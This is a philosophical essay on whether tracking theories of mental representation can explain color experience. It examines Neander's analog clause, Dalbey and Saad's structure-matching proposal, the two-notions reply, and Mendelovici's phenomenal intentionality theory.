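The analog clause takes priority wherever it applies. Two sets of items are analogs if the similarities and differences within one set mirror those within the other in certain respects.

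For example, suppose an animal evolved to represent distances by the firing rate of a nerve cell, with 10 spikes per second for one meter, 20 for two meters and 40 for four, but none of its ancestors ever saw anything exactly three meters away. Natural selection then never favored the system for responding to that distance, so the causal clause does not imply that a rate of 30 represents three meters. The analog clause does imply this, because 30 lies midway between 20 and 40 just as three lies midway between two and four. The distality principle ensures that the cell represents how far away the object is, rather than the pattern on the retina that carries this information.

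The states that represent colors also seem to form an orderly system. In the opponent-process theory, violet, red and yellow might correspond to these signals, where positive numbers stand for red and yellow and negative ones for green and blue:

| Color | Red–green | Yellow–blue |
|---|---|---|
| Violet | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red | +1 | 0 |
| Yellow | 0 | +1 |

Summed across the two channels, violet and red differ by 1, while yellow differs from each of them by 2. But Neander accepts that "kolors", her name for the reflectances these states respond to, do not have matching similarities. The kolors for violet and red are less like each other than either is like the kolor for yellow. The states are therefore not analogs of kolors, so the analog clause does not apply to color. The causal clause applies instead, and it implies that BLUE represents a kolor.

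Mendelovici and Bourget find it odd that color representations, which look like a good example of an analog system, turn out not to be one. Neander suggests that something is a representation because it belongs to a system whose internal relations are supposed to mirror relations in the world. Mendelovici and Bourget note that if the relations among color states do not mirror those among kolors, the theory leaves it unclear why color states count as representations.

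Neander might apply the analog clause to color by borrowing Byrne and Hilbert's hue magnitudes. Her definition requires a match only in certain respects, and reflectance types resemble one another in these magnitudes roughly as colors do. She would need to limit which respects count, though. Even then, BLUE would represent a kolor and the qualitative mismatch would remain. The analog clause uses internal structure to determine which external item a state represents, so it cannot give a state a content of a different kind from the items it tracks.

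### The missing shade of blue

David Hume imagined a man who had seen every shade of blue except one. Hume thought that if the man saw all the others in order, he would notice a gap and could imagine the missing shade. Tracking theories face a similar problem if people can experience a shade that never occurred in the circumstances that determine content. Neander's causal clause implies that nobody could represent that shade, because no visual system evolved to respond to it.

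Dalbey and Saad (2022), in *Internal constraints for phenomenal externalists*, argue that there are probably real cases of this kind. Chemists have made a pigment whose shade of blue apparently does not occur in nature. In some experiments, people viewing an image held fixed on the retina reported seeing reddish greens and bluish yellows, colors that plausibly nothing has. People can also hear sounds of up to about 100 kHz, above the usual limit of about 20 kHz, through vibrations in the bones around the ear. The smell of gasoline is a more familiar example, since gasoline did not exist when the human sense of smell evolved.

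The pigment is a doubtful case because many reflectances look the same, so a new chemical could produce a combination of cone responses that people's ancestors often had. The other cases are harder to dismiss, at least for theories on which tracking depends on history. If tracking depends instead on what a state would respond to in good conditions, a theory can accommodate the gasoline case, but according to Dalbey and Saad it has trouble with the flavors of crops that no longer exist. A theorist could combine several tracking relations to cover all the cases. Dalbey and Saad think this might give the right contents but would be an inelegant explanation.

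### Letting internal structure select the shade

Dalbey and Saad propose a theory that they call structure matching tracking intentionalism. It relies on the distinction between a determinable, such as being colored, and its determinates, which are more specific ways of having it, such as being navy blue. According to the theory, a person has an experience of a quality F if and only if she is in an internal state x such that:

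1. x plays the functional role that makes a state eligible to be an experience,
2. x tracks a determinable that has F as a determinate, and
3. F is the determinate whose structure most closely matches the internal structure of x.

Dalbey and Saad do not say which functional role the first condition requires, but availability for reasoning is one candidate. The second condition connects the state to the world, and the third uses the state's own structure to determine which shade it represents.

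Suppose that a person looks at a cup and goes into a state that tracks the property of being colored. In this state, her red–green signal is −0.2 and her yellow–blue signal is −0.8. If one describes shades by how greenish and bluish they are on the same scales, the theory compares the state with each shade:

| Shade | Red–green | Yellow–blue | Total difference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure blue | 0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
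| Slightly greenish blue | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Turquoise | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Purple | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The cup looks slightly greenish blue to her because that shade is the closest match. If Mabel's wiring gave her signals of 0 and −1 when she looked at the same cup, it would look pure blue to her. Pautz had complained that there was no simple rule for combining tracking with internal structure, and this theory provides one.

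The rule is less definite than the numbers make it look. Dalbey and Saad leave open what structure is and how to measure a match. They suggest, as one option, comparing a state's place in the network of similarities among brain states with a color's place in the network of similarities among colors. If the standard for a match were too loose, almost any state would match almost any quality, and the theory would not select a shade. The theory would also need a rule for cases where two shades match a state equally well.

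The theory has a straightforward account of the missing shade. If the missing shade lies midway between pure blue and the slightly greenish blue, a state with signals of −0.1 and −0.9 would match it. The person can represent the shade because her state tracks blueness or color in general, even if nobody has ever seen it. But the state may also be new. A theorist who thinks tracking depends on history would then have to say that a broader type of state tracks color and that this state inherits its connection with color from that type.

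If the cup in the example is really pure blue, the person misrepresents its shade, even in good light and with healthy eyes. Dalbey and Saad expect such errors to be common, and they see no reason evolution would prevent them. If a nutritious fruit and a poisonous one were very similar shades of greenish blue, animals whose brain states exaggerated the difference could more easily avoid the poison. Errors about shape would be less likely to persist, because an animal that treated round things as triangular would probably not survive long.

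The theory therefore allows people to be consistently and usefully wrong about shades, as Mendelovici thinks a theory of content should. But it does not allow the same kind of error about whether things are colored at all, because a state must track the property of being colored in order to represent a shade. Mendelovici could restate her companion argument with "something is colored" in place of "something is red", and the theory would still make the conclusion too easy to reach.

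### Isolated duplicates

Dalbey and Saad use an imaginary case to explain why the theory still needs tracking if internal structure determines the shade. By an extremely unlikely accident, a lump of brain tissue forms in a vat in a distant galaxy, in exactly the same physical state as the brain of Ruth, who is looking at a blueberry. They call the lump Swampy. It has no past or evolutionary history, and nothing blue is near it. It also has no body, and one could connect it to many different bodies, so nothing about its future behavior links its state to blue things.

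If experience depended only on what happens inside the brain, Swampy would have the same experience of a round blue thing as Ruth. Dalbey and Saad think Swampy probably does not have this experience, because it has no significant physical connection with blueness or roundness. Their theory gives the same result, because Swampy's state does not track color, so its internal structure has no range of colors to select from. Ruth could still hallucinate a blueberry in an empty room, because her brain states would keep their connections with color through her past, her species or the way they respond in good conditions.

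Many philosophers have the opposite intuition, that an exact duplicate of a conscious brain would have the same experiences. Dalbey and Saad give this intuition little weight. They argue that it does not follow by logic alone from the physical description of the duplicate, and that it is not common sense, because people ordinarily suppose that seeing a blueberry involves the blueberry. If it rests on scientific evidence, its defenders should produce that evidence. That demand is fair, but it also applies to Dalbey and Saad's own judgment, since nobody can find out what Swampy experiences. The case shows what the theory implies but gives it little independent support.

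### Qualitative or only structural mismatch

The theory is designed to remove structural mismatch. Whether it also removes qualitative mismatch depends on what colors are. Dalbey and Saad leave that open, assuming only that colors do not depend on perceivers' responses.

If colors are reflectance types, the shade that the person's state selects is a reflectance type, and the theory does not explain why it should seem to be a simple bluish quality. Even the structural problem may return, because the same reflectance type can count as mixed by the magnitudes that fit human vision and as unmixed by those that fit Mabel's. Something has to determine which of these structures the type has before an internal state can select it by matching its structure.

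If colors are primitive, the theory can avoid both mismatches. The theory would also make primitivism easier to defend. On Permuted Earth, pink cucumbers still have some primitive color, so the inhabitants' states could track the property of being colored, and the structure of those states would make the cucumbers look green. What people represent would no longer depend on a lucky match between colors and reflectances, though they would still need that match to see the right shades.

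But the theory needs things to have primitive, or edenic, colors. If nothing has such a color, as Mendelovici and Chalmers suspect, then no state can track one, and the second condition fails for every shade. If surfaces do have such colors, they also have reflectances, so the theorist has to explain why a visual state tracks the color and not the reflectance. Internal structure cannot settle this, because it only selects a shade from the range that tracking has already provided.

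## Reply three: two different things called representation

Unlike the earlier replies, this one denies that tracking theories and the argument from color use "represents" in the same sense. In premise 1, the word might refer to a relation that cognitive scientists use to explain how brains process information, while in premise 3 it might refer to how a cup looks to a person. BLUE could then represent a reflectance in the scientific sense and something like edenic blue in the everyday sense, and the tracking theory would have made no false prediction.

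Mendelovici and Bourget recommend that their opponents adopt something close to this reply. They think tracking theories may be good accounts of representation in cognitive science, but caution against assuming that they also explain the aboutness of ordinary thoughts and experiences. Whether tracking theorists should accept this limit depends on what they want a theory of content to explain.

### Neander's principles for assigning content

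Neander opens her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental* with everyday cases, such as tasting coffee and imagining a walk on Mars. But as Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, point out, the rest of the book is almost entirely about states that nobody notices by introspection. Her main example is the visual processing that leads a toad to snap at its prey. Philosophers disagree about whether the toad's visual state represents food or just something small, dark and moving. To settle such questions without assuming a theory of content, Neander proposes two principles that she thinks fit the way scientists explain the toad's behavior:

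1. Perceptual representations must be normally causally sensitive to what they represent.
2. Visual content must come from the retinas, by way of later processing.

The toad's neurons respond to how a thing looks, and they would respond the same way to something that looked like a worm but had no nutritional value. The first principle therefore counts against the view that the toad represents *food*. According to the second principle, the retina carries information about visible features, such as shape and location. Later processing would have to infer any invisible feature, such as being nutritious, from visible ones. Neander concludes that the toad represents something small, dark and moving. If nothing is edenic blue, no visual system could be sensitive to that color, so the first principle also excludes it from the contents of color vision.

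Mendelovici and Bourget object that the first principle already states a causal theory in loose terms, and the same objection may apply to the second. If "extracting" content means producing a state that carries part of the information (in Dretske's sense) in an earlier state, then the second principle also assumes that content depends on information. Both principles are more plausible as rules for explaining how an animal's brain picks out features that matter to the animal, which is why Mendelovici and Bourget think they may suit the scientific notion of representation.

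A conference abstract, *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion about the first principle. Scientists describe certain neurons in the toad as sensitive to wormlike stimuli, which is a claim about what makes the neurons fire. To derive a claim about content from this, Neander needs a premise from her own theory, that content requires causal sensitivity. Scientists' descriptions are also too inconsistent for contents to be read directly from them. Three studies of the same type of cell in the moth's ear variously mention bats' echolocation calls, ultrasound and the risk of predation by bats.

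Neander also argues for tracking theories from the practice of cognitive science. Scientists explain cognition by positing systems whose function is to carry information. Information is about something, and a system can fail to perform its function, so she thinks these systems have a kind of aboutness that allows for error. Mendelovici and Bourget reply in their review that such functions could exist without producing intentionality, and that intentionality could arise in some other way. They also do not think the possibility of error is enough to make a state a representation. The states that Fodor's theory describes can occur without the things the theory pairs them with, yet Neander would not accept that this makes them representations.

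### Easy and hard problems of aboutness

Mendelovici and Bourget (2023), in *Facing up to the problem of intentionality*, extend this criticism from Neander to naturalistic theories in general. Mendelovici summarizes their position in the comments on Gualtiero Piccinini's Brains Blog post *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, which criticizes their paper. They distinguish "easy" problems of aboutness from a "hard" one, much as Chalmers does for consciousness. The easy problems include explaining the kind of representation that the sciences of the mind and brain invoke, the aboutness in folk psychological explanations, and the intensionality, with an "s", of reports about what people think. The hard problem is to explain the phenomenon that people notice when they think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup.

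The easy problems are easy only by comparison. Jonathan Edwards, who works in biomedical science and the philosophy of mind, writes in a comment on the same post that neuroscientists cannot say whether a single representation involves one neuron, a thousand or a million.

Mendelovici and Bourget claim only that the hard problem is conceptually distinct from the easy ones. The representations of cognitive science might turn out to have the feature that people notice in their own thoughts, but a tracking theorist would have to argue for this by showing that tracking is sufficient for intentionality and that the theory makes correct predictions about everyday cases. The first is difficult because a full account of what a state tracks does not seem to explain why its owner is aware of anything, and color is a problem for the second.

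Separating the problems makes some objections to tracking theories less serious. In their review, Mendelovici and Bourget imagine a system with five states that represent acceleration. Natural selection has paired the first state with no acceleration, the second with anything up to 1 meter per second squared, and the fifth with anything above 5. The third and fourth states never occurred while the system was evolving. Neander's rule for analog systems implies that they represent accelerations between 1 and 5, but it does not fix the boundary between the two. The boundary could be at 2 or at 3, because she allows the spacing of the states to distort the spacing of what they represent. This is a defect in a theory of experience if experiences have definite contents. But Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that the contents in cognitive science may be somewhat indeterminate, in which case the theory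 could leave the boundary open.

Some philosophers already limit themselves to the scientific notion. *What really lives in the swamp* says that its purpose, "like Shea's and Neander's", is to understand representation as it occurs in cognitive science, and it leaves aside whether there is a deeper kind. It discusses Swampman, an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that appears when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman seems to have thoughts, but he has no evolutionary history, so teleological theories imply that he represents nothing. Defenders of these theories reply that representation is a scientific kind, like a species, so what counts as representation depends on the kind's role in real explanations and not on intuitions about an imaginary creature.

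A tracking theorist could try to dismiss intuitions about color in the same way. This would be reasonable if the theory were only about what neuroscientists need in order to explain color vision. It would be less reasonable for Neander, because seeing a blue cup is the same sort of case as tasting coffee, which she used to explain what her theory was about, and neither case is fantastical.

### Piccinini: start with unconscious states

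Piccinini thinks that philosophers and neuroscientists have made progress on intentionality itself. He objects to basing a theory of intentionality on consciousness because much intentionality is unconscious. People have beliefs, desires and fears that they are not aware of, and such a theory does not seem to explain them. He therefore proposes to explain unconscious intentionality first, in terms of internal representations with suitable functions and contents, and to bring in consciousness only where necessary.

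He gives several examples of progress. He and Eric Thomson have argued that neuroscientists observe neural representations rather than merely posit them. He has also proposed that people can deliberately think about things that do not exist because the brain recombines neural representations and keeps track of how far the result departs from its background simulation of the world.

Piccinini does not think a theorist needs a separate argument that the proposed basis is sufficient for intentionality, since whatever explains intentionality is automatically sufficient for it. Mendelovici agrees but points out that the theorist must first show that the theory explains intentionality. She also worries that starting with unconscious states changes the subject. A theorist might notice that thoughts can be false, find that some unconscious states can also be in error, and conclude that both have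 intentionality. Mendelovici argues that a feature as abstract as the capacity for error can occur without intentionality, so finding it in both kinds of state does not show that both have intentionality.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. Piccinini grants that a full account of conscious intentionality must involve consciousness, and says that most tracking theorists know they do not yet have such an account. Mendelovici accepts that some naturalistic theory is probably right about the unconscious states that cognitive scientists posit. But Piccinini thinks that conscious and unconscious states share important aspects of intentionality, such as the ability to be about what is false or nonexistent, and that explaining these aspects is therefore progress on the hard problem. Mendelovici thinks that conscious states also have an entirely different kind of feature, and that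 this feature is what people have in mind when they wonder how one thing can be about another.

Piccinini's account of recombination could explain how people think about Pegasus, but not how they represent a simple quality such as edenic blue. If premise 3 is true, the progress he describes does not extend to color experience, which is one of the most ordinary kinds of experience. He could reply that explaining consciousness will also explain color, but then something other than tracking would give color experience its content.

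### What a state tracks and what it presents

Kriegel (2013), in *Two Notions of Mental Representation*, draws a similar distinction without tying it to cognitive science. He imagines a brain in a vat whose stream of consciousness is just like his own. Whenever the machine that stimulates the brain is in state S1, the brain has an experience like seeing an apple. Some philosophers say this experience represents an apple, and others, following Putnam, say it represents S1. Kriegel thinks both are right. The experience objectively represents S1, because it tracks S1, and subjectively represents an apple, or at least an apple-looking thing, because that is what it presents to the brain.

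He argues that either kind of representation can vary independently of the other, or occur without it. The table lists his cases, followed by the blue cup case as Mendelovici describes it.

| Case | What the state tracks | What it presents to its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Brain in a vat | state S1 of the machine | an apple-looking thing |
| Person with inverted colors looking at snow | the same surface features as an ordinary person's state | something black |
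| Rings in a tree trunk | the tree's age | nothing |
| Disembodied soul alone in empty space | nothing | whatever your experiences present to you |
| Person looking at a blue cup | a reflectance | edenic blue |

Kriegel says that we can imagine an experience presenting one thing and tracking another only in fantastic circumstances. If the argument from color is correct, this mismatch occurs whenever anyone sees a colored thing.

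Kriegel thinks the familiar tracking theories are promising accounts of objective representation but do not cover subjective representation. A tracking theorist could respond by denying that subjective representation exists or by explaining it in terms of tracking. Robert Rupert takes the first option. According to Alter's review of *Current Controversies in Philosophy of Mind*, Rupert holds that the brain in the vat merely seems to represent an apple, and that it seems to because it uses the same internal state that ordinary people use to track apples. This explanation does not work for the blue cup. If nothing has edenic blue, nobody's internal states track it, so the appearance that BLUE represents it must have another explanation.

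Kriegel considers several versions of the second option and finds one fairly promising. On that version, an experience might track one thing while a further state, directed at the experience, represents it as tracking another, and the experience would then present the second thing to its subject. But he doubts that a brain in a vat could acquire a state that tracks apple-trackers, since it has never had an apple-tracker. Color is again harder. A brain in a vat at least shares a universe with creatures that track apples, but if nothing has edenic blue, no edenic-blue-tracker has ever existed for a further state to detect. The theorist would have to explain how the further state misrepresents BLUE as an edenic-blue-tracker, which is the original problem again.

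### Papineau: experience without representation

David Papineau accepts a tracking theory of representation but denies that conscious experience is essentially representational. In his 2021 book *The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, he argues that an experience's conscious character is an intrinsic quality of the person who has it. He compares experiences to marks on paper, which might have meant something else or nothing. An experience represents something only by having truth conditions, which it gets from its correlations with the person's environment.

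Papineau can therefore accept that there is something bluish about seeing a cup and that this quality is not a reflectance. He marks such qualities with an asterisk. The person's state has the quality blue* and represents the cup as blue, where blue is a physical property. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), Papineau adds that the mismatch between similarities among experiences and similarities among physical properties is no objection to identifying colors with physical properties. He thinks it undermines only the view that physical properties are literally part of an experience's conscious character.

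On this view, premise 3 rests on confusing a quality of the experience with a property the experience represents. But the blueness seems to be on the cup, and Papineau grants that experience has a structure that encourages people to think this way. It contains elements, which he calls "quasi-objects", that hold together over time and do not move when the person does. He argues that it is still a mistake to think these elements exist outside the mind.

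His account of introspection would also weaken the evidence for premise 3. He thinks that people learn about their experiences indirectly, by noting what the experiences incline them to believe. A person looking at a red triangle notices that she is inclined to accept that something is red and triangular, and so learns that her experience is true if something is. Through introspection she would then learn about the tracked property, not about a simple quality. Mendelovici (2023), in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience*, objects that she would first have to know which external conditions her states correlate with. Two people with opposite color experiences in the same surroundings would also reach the same conclusions by introspection, and neither would have evidence about which experiences were hers. This seems a serious difficulty for Papineau, who criticizes other theories for positing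 conscious differences that people cannot detect.

Mendelovici otherwise agrees with much of his picture. She argues that his quasi-objects and their qualities are contents in an important sense, because they make up how things seem to a person. She distinguishes having such contents from having truth conditions. She also rejects his claim that truth depends on correlations. Suppose a brain in a vat worries that it is in a vat. It wants to know whether the world is the way it seems, so it would not be reassured to learn that most of its experiences are "true" because states of a computer reliably cause them.

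Papineau shares the intuition that the brain is wrong about something, but he does not see how Mendelovici's proposal explains it. If she merely wants to call the structure of experience "intentionality", he will "let the terminology pass". But he thinks she has not shown that this structure amounts to a claim about the world. If an experience and the world need not resemble each other, it is hard to see what it would mean for the world to conform to the experience. Mendelovici suggests that people might refer directly to their experiences and define truth conditions from there. Papineau takes this to mean that an experience is true if the world has the power that typically causes it. The computer has that power, so the brain's experiences would still be true.

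This exchange raises a problem for the argument from reliable misrepresentation. In that argument, Mendelovici says that color experiences may be false every time, which requires them to have truth conditions that reflectances do not satisfy. In this exchange, she says that conscious qualities do not usually fix their own truth conditions, and that it "remains to be seen" whether people can specify such conditions from within consciousness. If they cannot, it is unclear whether seeing a cup as blue is an error. The problem affects the argument from color less, because that argument requires only that what the experience presents differs from what it tracks.

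### Content as a convenient description

Frances Egan denies that there is an objective representation relation for either side to explain. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she holds that theories in cognitive science describe causal processes and correlations with the environment, and that talk of content is an informal "gloss" on these, which scientists choose to suit their purposes. They might say that a frog's visual state represents a fly when describing the frog's place in its environment, food when explaining how the frog survives, and a small dark moving thing when explaining how the mechanism works.

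If Egan is right, it is a mistake to ask which content BLUE really has. A vision scientist could say it represents a reflectance, and someone explaining why a child fetched a certain cup could say it represents blue. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, finds the argument from frogs and toads unpersuasive. Even if nobody can say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, they may still represent something, and the way the mechanism works rules out many answers.

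Egan's approach is also less convincing for conscious experience. The cup already looks a certain way to the person who sees it, without her choosing a description of it to explain her own behavior. Egan treats seeing something red as having the kind of experience people typically have when they face something red. As Orlandi notes, this leaves open what that experience consists in, which is the question the mismatch argument raises.

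### Is the dispute verbal?

If two philosophers disagree only about the word "represents", they should have nothing left to argue about once they stop using it. Mendelovici and a theorist who wants only to explain how neuroscientists use the word are in this position. The theorist can agree that BLUE responds to reflectances, that cups seem to have a simple quality, and that her own theory does not explain why they seem that way. Mendelovici herself says that how to use "intentionality" is a terminological question.

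A disagreement remains with the other theorists. Someone who thinks the bluish quality is a reflectance disagrees with someone who thinks it is not, whatever they call the relation between the quality and BLUE. Piccinini and Mendelovici disagree about whether explaining unconscious states helps explain how things seem to people. Papineau and Mendelovici disagree about whether an experience could be wrong about the world without any contribution from the environment.

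Dretske and Tye cannot use the reply from two notions, because they rely on tracked content to explain phenomenal character. If the tracked content is not what the experience presents, their explanation fails. Neander could use the reply, but she would be giving up what she describes as her main goal for a secondary one.

If both notions are legitimate, the mismatch argument does not refute tracking theories of scientific representation. It shows that they do not also explain what experiences present, at least for color. But the mismatch is one of the main reasons for separating the notions, so someone who denies premise 3 has little reason to accept that BLUE has two contents. A tracking theorist who adopts this reply therefore concedes most of what Mendelovici wants.

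Anyone who separates the two kinds of content also has to explain why they so often agree. When a person's visual system tracks a tomato as round, the tomato also looks round to her, which would be a strange coincidence if the two kinds of content were unrelated. Natural selection might explain the agreement if how things look affects what people do, since errors about shape do more harm than consistent errors about color.

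## Does the mismatch support grounding content in consciousness?

If every reply open to tracking theorists fails, tracking alone does not make BLUE represent the blueness people see. It does not follow that phenomenal character does, since something else could. Mendelovici gives separate arguments for the phenomenal intentionality theory, on which all original intentionality arises from consciousness.

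### The matching argument

On this theory, what BLUE represents depends on what it is like to see the blue cup. There is something bluish about the experience, so the theory predicts that BLUE represents a bluish quality. We find such a quality when we introspect, whereas tracking theories predict that BLUE represents a reflectance. Stratman calls this Mendelovici's matching argument and quotes her claim that the theory "succeeds precisely where these other theories fail".

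The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Phenomenal Intentionality* (Bourget and Mendelovici 2016, revised May 2026) describes this as an important consideration but not a complete case. It distinguishes weak, moderate and strong versions of the theory. The weak version says that some states get their content from phenomenal character alone. The moderate version adds that all other content derives at least partly from such states, and the strong version denies that any other states have intentionality. Mendelovici defends the strong version. Even a perfect match for color would support only the weak version, because it would not show where thoughts about politics or numbers get their contents.

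### Is the match trivial?

A tracking theory's prediction about the content of BLUE could turn out to be false. Researchers can find out what BLUE tracks by measuring the cup's reflectance, while a person finds out what it represents by introspection, and the two results may differ. The phenomenal intentionality theory seems to face no such risk, because a person relies on introspection to find out both what her experience is like and what it represents.

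The difficulty is greatest for Mendelovici's own version, which identifies original intentionality with phenomenal consciousness. As Woodward explains, she holds this view partly because a person looking at a white page finds only one whiteness in the experience. It would be arbitrary to call it the phenomenal character and not the content, or the reverse, so Mendelovici concludes that it is both. But a single quality cannot fail to match itself. A theory on which every experience represents whatever it seems to represent would handle BLUE equally well without explaining anything.

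Mendelovici can reply that her theory could fail in other cases. Conscious thoughts with rich contents but no matching phenomenal character would count against it, and some critics think people have such thoughts. The psychological role of BLUE also provides some evidence, independent of introspection, that it represents a simple quality. The theory is therefore testable, but color is not a severe test of it.

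The match also leaves open whether character explains content or content explains character. Charles Siewert argued in 1998 that when things seem to a person just as they do when something looks X-shaped, she is right if an X-shaped thing is there and wrong otherwise. He concluded that how things seem is enough to give her experience content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brie Gertler objected that experiences might instead have their phenomenal character because of what they represent. An experience of blue could likewise have its character because it represents blue.

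Saying that character and content are identical does not answer Gertler, because identity is symmetric. Mendelovici and Bourget accept that phenomenal states are intentional states as well as the reverse. Water is H2O, but chemists explain water in terms of H2O because that description is more basic. Mendelovici would similarly have to show that calling a state bluish describes it more fundamentally than saying that it represents blue.

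### Is tracking the wrong kind of ingredient?

Mendelovici claims that tracking could not produce intentionality even where it picks out the right property, and this claim does not depend on any mismatch. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is mysterious how merely tracking an item could allow a person to notice it or reason about it. Consciousness seems better suited to the task. Arguably, nobody can conceive of a person having a reddish experience without thereby representing redness.

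This complaint about tracking is weaker than the argument from color. Like the usual arguments against physicalism, it concerns what people cannot infer, so a tracking theorist can give the physicalist's reply that people think of one thing in two ways. Mendelovici and Bourget allow that this reply might work against arguments of that kind. It is just as hard to see how neural activity could make anyone conscious, yet many philosophers do not conclude that neurons are the wrong ingredient for consciousness.

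The claim about reddish experience is also disputed. Papineau denies that an experience represents anything just because of its character. The disagreement comes partly from different definitions. Mendelovici defines intentionality by pointing to clear cases, as the feature that people notice in their thoughts and experiences and want to describe with words like "about" and "of". An experience in which a tomato looks red almost automatically counts as representing redness on this definition, but it does not on Papineau's, which requires truth conditions.

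### Other theories that avoid the mismatch

The mismatch may not support Mendelovici's theory by elimination, because a functional role theory might also assign BLUE a bluish content. On a functional role theory, a representation's content depends on its causal connections with other representations, sensory stimulation and bodily movements. The content of BLUE therefore need not be something in the environment, such as a reflectance.

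Mendelovici and Bourget argue that these theories fail to assign any definite content. They assume that causal roles would fix contents through logic, so that one representation causes another just when the content of the first entails the content of the second. However, different sets of contents can have the same logical relations. Imagine a world containing a cup that really is blue and a lemon that is not, and someone who has names for both:

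| Representation | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| CUP | refers to the cup | refers to the lemon |
| LEMON | refers to the lemon | refers to the cup |
| BLUE | true of the cup only | true of the lemon only |
| CUP is BLUE | true | true |
| LEMON is BLUE | false | false |

The two interpretations agree in all other possible worlds. Every thought is therefore true in exactly the same worlds on both, and the same entailments hold. If roles determine only which contents entail which, nothing about this person's roles favors the ordinary interpretation. One can repeat the swap with any number of objects, so the contents would be highly indefinite.

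A functional role theorist could add David Lewis's suggestion that some properties are more natural than others and so better candidates to be what people mean. This would count against the swapped interpretation, which gives BLUE an unnatural content that covers blue things everywhere except in one world, where it covers a lemon. But the suggestion may not solve a further difficulty with color. In the opponent-process theory, reversing the sign of every signal in the yellow–blue channel would preserve the differences among the signals. Internal similarities could therefore place blue opposite yellow without determining which is which.

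The phenomenal intentionality theory does not explain how the brain determines this either. It starts from the fact that the experience is bluish and leaves a theory of consciousness to explain why. If that explanation involved functional roles, those roles would help determine content after all.

Some theorists combine functional roles with tracking. They might say that color representations get their contents by tracking, and that other representations get theirs from their connections to the color representations. This would make contents more definite, but Mendelovici and Bourget point out that it would bring back the mismatch for color.

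Alternatively, representation may have no explanation in more basic terms. One can then simply say that BLUE represents edenic blue. Mendelovici objects to one form of this view, on which a person who sees a tomato stands in a basic relation to an abstract item, such as the proposition that something is red and round. She thinks a relation to something abstract could not affect what the person does or give them a reason to believe anything. In their 2024 dialogue, Bourget and Mendelovici contrast this relational view with the "aspect view", on which contents are aspects of mental states themselves. Mendelovici holds the aspect view. On this view, it is easy to see how people could represent a color that nothing has, since they need not be related to anything that has it.

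Pautz replies that one can avoid abstract items without accepting the aspect view. Perhaps "she represents that something is red and round" states a basic fact about the person, which does not consist in a relation to a proposition or anything else. Papineau complains that Pautz keeps his view coherent "only by abandoning all explanatory ambitions". The complaint seems fair, but Mendelovici's view has only a modest advantage here, since it replaces two unexplained things, consciousness and representation, with one. The color case does not favor her view over Pautz's, because both assign BLUE the same content. Pautz's proposal is also not entirely a rival to hers, because he too thinks that experience is the starting point for explaining other content.

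### Thoughts that seem richer than their phenomenal character

The phenomenal intentionality theory may also make false predictions. Suppose someone thinks that 68 plus 57 equals 125. She may have an image of the numerals or hear the words in her head, but nothing in her experience seems to correspond to each number and to addition. If content comes from phenomenal character, her thought seems to have too little phenomenal character to account for its content.

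Some defenders say that thinking has a rich phenomenal character of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Pitt's work up to 2024 as an example. It also describes a case from Mendelovici (2010) in which one person mistakenly uses the word "megagon" for a figure with a thousand sides, while another correctly uses it for a figure with a million. Both figures look like circles, so the two people might have the same image and the same word in mind while thinking of different shapes. If their thoughts feel different, the difference must come from what they are thinking. But it is hard to say whether they do. Robert Wilson reported thinking twice that George Bush was President, once with images from television and once with no distinctive experience that he could notice.

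Mendelovici takes another approach because she thinks the phenomenal character of thought is thin. She distinguishes a thought's immediate content, which is what the thinker is aware of as she thinks, from its alleged content, which is what people would ordinarily say she thinks. The immediate content of the thought about 125 might be only that certain number-like things are related in a certain way. It works as a tag for the full arithmetical content. If the thinker reflected enough, she would judge that the immediate content "cashes out" into the arithmetical content, and this disposition connects her with the alleged content. Mendelovici calls the result derived representation and does not count it as intentionality.

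Mendelovici's claim about thought seems similar to what tracking theorists say about color. They say that BLUE seems to represent a simple quality but really represents a reflectance, and she says that a thought that seems to represent a sum really represents something sketchier. Introspection supports her claim better than theirs, since a person who thinks quickly about a sum may well find little in her mind. But folk psychology, which Mendelovici and Bourget accept as a test of theories of content, supports the view that the thought represents the sum, so Mendelovici has to give folk psychology less weight here.

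Several critics doubt that these dispositions supply the missing content. Pautz imagines a child, Lina, who lives alone on an island and has no language. She surely has beliefs about particular things around her, but she may never be disposed to think that one content cashes out into another. Mendelovici suggests that such thoughts are undemanding enough for children and animals, but Pautz doubts there is evidence for this. Stratman describes a father who believes all day that he must collect his daughter from school at three. On Mendelovici's view, his belief is intentional only when he is thinking of it, though it guides him the whole time. Stratman worries that her definition of intentionality favors this result from the start.

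Woodward adds evidence from speech. When people heard a sentence in which a cough or gap replaced the start of a word ending in "eel", they reported hearing "wheel" if the sentence was about an axle and "peel" if it was about an orange. Their beliefs about wheels and oranges seem to have affected what they heard without becoming conscious. If so, those beliefs have contents that do not depend on what people would say about them on reflection, and a person could be wrong about her own beliefs even after careful thought. In *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Mendelovici (2019) answers that derived representation is not meant to explain such processes, and that most of the unconscious states involved have contents only in the sense that they track things and have functional roles.

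Her answer is consistent, but it relies on tracking to explain much of what people do. It also shows how little the color case supports her strong version of the theory. A moderate theorist can agree with her about color and still say that thoughts and unconscious beliefs have genuine contents, derived partly from conscious experience and partly from their causal connections.

### White walls and moods

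Woodward also questions whether the character of a visual experience is identical to its content. From his desk, he sees two white walls meeting a white ceiling. Light from a window falls on each surface differently, so he is aware of many shades of white and gray, but all three surfaces also look uniformly white. He suggests that the varying shades are qualities of the experience itself, while the uniform white is what it represents. If he is right, an experience can have a grayish character without representing anything as gray.

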